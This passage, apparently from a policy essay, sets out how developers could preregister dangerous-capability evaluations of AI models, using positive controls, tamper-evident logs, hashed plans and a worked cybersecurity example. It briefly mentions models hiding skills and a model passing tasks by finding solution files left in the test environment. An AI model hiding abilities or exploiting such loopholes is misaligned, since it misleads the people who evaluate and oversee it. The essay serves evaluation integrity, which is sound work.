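A *positive control* checks that a test can find an ability when it is there. The simplest kind mixes in tasks that an earlier model has solved reliably. Suppose a plan includes 40 such tasks, expects the model to solve each one 95 percent of the time, and counts the test as valid only if the model solves at least 35. If the test works properly, the model will reach 35 with a probability of 98.6 percent. If a software fault ruins a quarter of all runs, that probability falls to 1.3 percent. Without the control, the fault could go unnoticed and reduce a true success rate of 65 percent to a falsely reassuring 49 percent. The control may also catch a degraded model, which the International Network warns about. Companies that host models sometimes compress or misconfigure them, and the damage can be hard to see in the overall score.

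Easy tasks can reveal a broken test, but they can't show whether evaluators searched well enough for hidden ability. To check the search, an outsider could train a model to hide a skill and see whether the evaluators find it without being told what it is. Uplift studies need controls too. In the laboratory trial with 153 novices, the researchers learned only after starting that their kits couldn't yield as much DNA as the plan required. A trained biologist might have discovered this by trying the tasks beforehand with the same kits.

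### Recording and checking the work

The International Network advises evaluators to keep the full inputs and outputs of each run, to record the model version, code version and settings, and to tag the run as debugging, development or final. The developer should attach the tag before the run starts. Otherwise, the developer could relabel a final run as debugging after seeing an unwelcome result.

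Published reports can't replace these logs. For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues collected about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing for 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the team's 5 percent threshold in about half of cases.

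A log contains only the runs that someone enters, so the best protection against unreported runs is for the outsider to keep the final tasks on its own computers and release them only when the developer announces a run. Evaluators also have reason to want this because, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, they need privacy just as developers do, for example to keep their test sets secret.

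The outsider then compares the plan, the logs and the draft report item by item, and publishes a short statement of any differences. The developer should name the outsider in the plan, so it can't look for a friendlier one after seeing the results.

It is hard to find someone independent. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the forum's more detailed rules, called AEF-1, don't cover recent jobs at the company, past consulting or pending job offers. The rules also can't stop an evaluator from worrying that a harsh report will lose it access to the next model.

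Disclosure won't resolve that worry, because developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, as *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes. A contract covering several future models would help more, and so would having a government institute assign the reviewer.

The registry should fill in the first column of the deviation table by copying each planned item, and ask the developer to enter what it did. Economists sent about twice as many useful replies when they received prefilled forms as when they received blank ones. The developer should then publish the report and the table by a fixed date, even if it decides not to release the model. *Audit Cards* (2025) warns that selective reporting can make even a rigorous evaluation misleading, and a registry that covered only released models would leave out the worst failures.

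### Different rules for good and bad news

Unplanned work can reveal a danger that the plan missed, but a developer can also use it to explain away a bad score. The scheme should therefore let a developer raise its risk estimate after any credible work, planned or not. The developer may use unplanned work to lower the estimate only if the outsider has reviewed that work and agrees.

Extra attempts can only add to the number of tasks a model has solved, so they can turn a cleared model into an uncleared one but never the reverse. However many attempts the developer adds, the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model can't rise above the registered rate. Removing successes after seeing them could raise it above that rate.

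The same rule settles what to do with tests that nobody registered. They can count against a model but not in its favour.

The main drawback of the rule is that a developer with a passing score would have no reason to look further, since more work could only hurt it. The registered minimum effort reduces this problem. Giving the outsider time for its own unplanned tests would also help, as would requiring developers to report any dangerous ability their staff notice in ordinary use. The rule will also cause some false alarms, because someone who tries enough prompts will occasionally succeed by luck. A developer that suspects this can ask the outsider to repeat the run.

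### Proving the date of a secret plan

Some plans contain details that could help an attacker, or help a later model recognise the test. A developer can keep such a plan secret and still prove that it existed by a certain date by publishing only its hash, the kind of code that Zhang used to lock each plan. A standard program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a 64-character hash. If an auditor later runs the program on the plan and gets the published hash, the plan must have existed when the developer published the hash, because nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

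The developer should first add a long random string to the file. Otherwise, somebody who knew the whole plan except the pass mark, a whole number from 0 to 400, could write all 401 possible files, hash each one and see which matched. The string prevents this because they would have to guess it too, and they would have no realistic chance of doing so.

Someone other than the developer also has to keep a dated copy of the plan's hash. Even then, a matching hash doesn't show that the developer filed only one plan. The developer could have filed ten with different pass marks and later revealed the one that suited its result. A registry can prevent this by numbering the filings, linking each to one evaluation and requiring developers to reveal them all. An outsider would still need the logs to see whether testing began before the filing date.

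Hashes can protect the logs as well. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can alter or delete the record of an old run without changing every later hash.

### A sample registration

Suppose a developer's experts think a model would cross the developer's cybersecurity threshold if it could break into 60 percent of a set of well-defended practice systems. No two systems share the same weakness, so the tasks are roughly independent. The developer registers this plan.

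| Item | Registered entry |
|---|---|
| Model | A named version with safeguards off; at most two versions in total |
| Tasks | 100 for tuning, 400 for the final test and 40 as positive controls; the outsider keeps the final tasks |
| Success | The model retrieves a hidden password within its token budget |
| Elicitation | At least 15 working days, two sets of tools and one round of further training; start at 10 million tokens per task and keep doubling until a doubling adds fewer than two tuning tasks; at least three more days for a second version |
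| Positive control | 35 or more of 40, or the test doesn't count |
| Clear | 220 or fewer of 400 |
| Flag | 240 or more of 400 |
| Crashes | Rerun the task |
| Publication | Within 60 days of the last run |

The plan allows for two versions because developers often update a model during testing. With one version, the mark for clearing it would be 223, as calculated earlier. A developer with two versions has two attempts to pass, so it splits the 5 percent risk of a false negative between them and lowers the mark to 220. Each version then has these chances.

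| True success rate | Cleared | Uncleared | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | under 0.1% | 2% | 98% |
| 60% | 2% | 45% | 52% |
| 55% | 52% | 46% | 2% |
| 50% | 98% | 2% | under 0.1% |

During elicitation, the model solves 36 of the 100 tuning tasks with 10 million tokens per task, 43 with 20 million, 47 with 40 million and 48 with 80 million. The last doubling adds only one task, so the evaluators stop raising the limit and use 80 million tokens per task in the final test.

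Partway through the final test, the developer finishes a new version that fixes a bug in how the model uses its tools. By then, version 1 has attempted 260 of the 400 tasks and solved 139. The developer can't add version 2's results to these, since the total wouldn't describe either model. Version 2 gets its own three days of elicitation and then attempts all 400 tasks, and the report will include version 1's partial score. Version 1 stays uncleared, so the developer can't later release it as safe.

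Version 2 solves 38 of the 40 control tasks and 214 of the 400 final tasks, which clears it. A week later, an engineer gives it a new set of tools for 50 of the tasks it failed, and it solves 12. This work wasn't in the plan, but it counts at once because it raises the score. The total is now 226, so the developer has to withdraw the clearance.

The developer then notices that the model solved eight tasks by finding solution files left in the test environment, a loophole that the International Network tells evaluators to watch for. Excluding those eight tasks would lower the score to 218, and the model would pass again, so the outsider has to review the claim. The outsider reads the transcripts and agrees about five of the eight. It then deletes the files and reruns those five tasks, and the model solves one. The final score is 222, and the model remains uncleared.

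| Change | When | Effect | Who approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced version 1 with version 2 | After 260 of 400 tasks | Restarted the count | Nobody had to, since the plan allowed it |
| Tried new tools on 50 failed tasks | After the final score | Raised it from 214 to 226 | Nobody had to, since it raised the score |
| Discounted five successes and reran the tasks | After the new tools | Lowered it from 226 to 222 | The outsider |

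The developer can still release the model with the safeguards it has promised for models above the threshold. It can also register another test with new tasks, but the first test would stay on the record, and the new pass mark would have to account for this being a third chance to pass.

### How existing proposals compare

The closest thing to a complete procedure is *PREP-Eval*, a protocol by Carro, Burnell and colleagues for evaluating any kind of AI. Evaluators set their goals, design the evaluation and file the plan in a time-stamped repository before collecting data. They then run pilots, document any resulting changes to the plan, and explain every deviation in the final report.

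Carro and colleagues also let evaluators adjust the analysis after a first look at the data. That is sensible for their worked examples, which include a customer service agent and a choice between two face recognition systems. In a dangerous capability evaluation, however, someone other than the evaluators should have to approve any adjustment that lowers the score. PREP-Eval is meant especially for small and medium-sized teams that lack their own procedures. The developers of the most capable models already have procedures, and they have a stronger motive to apply them loosely.

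*Evaluation Cards* mainly covers what evaluators report after a test. Its framework has a category for what to settle beforehand, such as the protocol, held-out tasks, pilots and contamination. But Reuel and colleagues leave commitments made before a run to separate preregistration systems, because evaluators seldom publish the information needed to fill in such fields and asking for it might discourage them. The cards could display a registration's number and date next to each score.

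RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects good practices for benchmarks and uplift studies of general-purpose AI (GPAI), from design to documentation. Developers could use it to decide what to put in a plan. The International Network's glossary goes further and describes preregistration as best practice. Under its definition, evaluators write, review and approve both the experiments and a draft of the report before they start setting up the model. However, the Network's guide covers only automated tests, not uplift studies.

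The strongest institution would be the secure registry that Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to run. Its review of the methods would work like the first stage of a registered report. An institute that already held the plan would also be well placed to compare it with the logs afterwards.

In 2026, the Evals-Consensus initiative ran a Delphi survey, in which experts answer in rounds and can change their answers after seeing the group's views. Its 121 participants agreed on 27 of 32 proposed practices. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes the resulting guidance, which covers how evaluators build, document, maintain and report their tests.

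But the participants disagreed about whether outsiders should be able to verify checks made before a run. The experts' vote suggests that developers may resist the parts of the scheme that outsiders can enforce, though it can't show whether such checks work. Journals were similarly reluctant to try using an extra reviewer to compare plans with papers.

### Cost, speed and secrecy

The final test in the example could use up to 32 billion tokens for each version. At $50 per million tokens, the price used in an outside review of Claude Mythos 5.1, that comes to $1.6 million. The real cost would probably be much lower, because a run ends when the model succeeds and a developer doesn't pay the retail price for its own model. A test with 100 tasks would cost a quarter as much but would often fail to clear a safe model.

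Reviewers of scientific papers have compared a plan with a report in less than an hour. Checking the logs will take longer, and nobody could read even one transcript of 80 million tokens from beginning to end. The outsider would have to draw a random sample of runs, use an AI model to find suspicious passages and then read those. If 20 of the 400 runs were faulty, a sample of 60 would have about a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

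The objection about speed is more serious. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access to GPT-6.2 Astra and delivering its final report, and the example's 15 working days of elicitation would have taken all of that time. Developers can save time by writing the plan before training ends and by doing most of the elicitation on an earlier version of the model.

Uplift studies with people take months, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a formula that predicts a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, using data from earlier models. Developers would then run a full study only as a spot check or when the prediction passed a preset level. Few good uplift studies exist, so the formula would rest on very little data. It would be safer to use it to justify running a study than to justify skipping one.

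A developer can avoid most of the secrecy problem by splitting the plan in two. It can publish the question, the model version, the number of tasks, the two marks and the outsider's name, but publish only a hash of the tasks and prompts. If it worries that a model might learn the marks and aim just below them, it can hash those too and reveal them after the test. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's ISED, favours as much transparency as possible by default. But AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* still lists what evaluators should share, and how flexible their templates should be, as open questions.

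### What laws and agreements require in advance

Few governments can make a developer test its model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions, but they were rarely binding. Only two binding provisions, one in the EU's AI Act and one in South Korea's Framework Act, imposed an evaluation on the developer. Most often, the organisation being evaluated conducts the evaluation itself.

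Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Carro and colleagues, signatories must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of the relevant risks. The International Network adds that these evaluations must have internal validity (the result is sound), external validity (it holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Under the code, developers also define measurable risk tiers in their frameworks, which comes closer to registration. But a developer could have measurable tiers and a reproducible test without telling anyone beforehand which score would clear the model. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted a voluntary guide, NIST AI 800-2. The network's guide, also voluntary, builds on it.

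California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a framework covering how they assess capability thresholds, and to summarise their risk assessments when they release a new model. This fixes something in advance, but developers have mostly written their thresholds in words. The state may go further, as News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported in October that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

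The White House's framework for testing models before release is less open than the developers' own frameworks. The Cato Institute complains that the public won't learn which companies it covers, who the evaluators are or what criteria they use. Even if the government has good reasons for secrecy, it could publish a hash of the criteria now and reveal the criteria later, which would show that it hadn't changed them to suit a result.

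AI companies may hire auditors before there are any rules for the auditors to apply. Reuters reported on December 3, 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31. The deadline for minimum standards on the companies' internal controls is January 31, 2027. In the meantime, the companies could give their auditors a dated copy of the plan for each upcoming evaluation.
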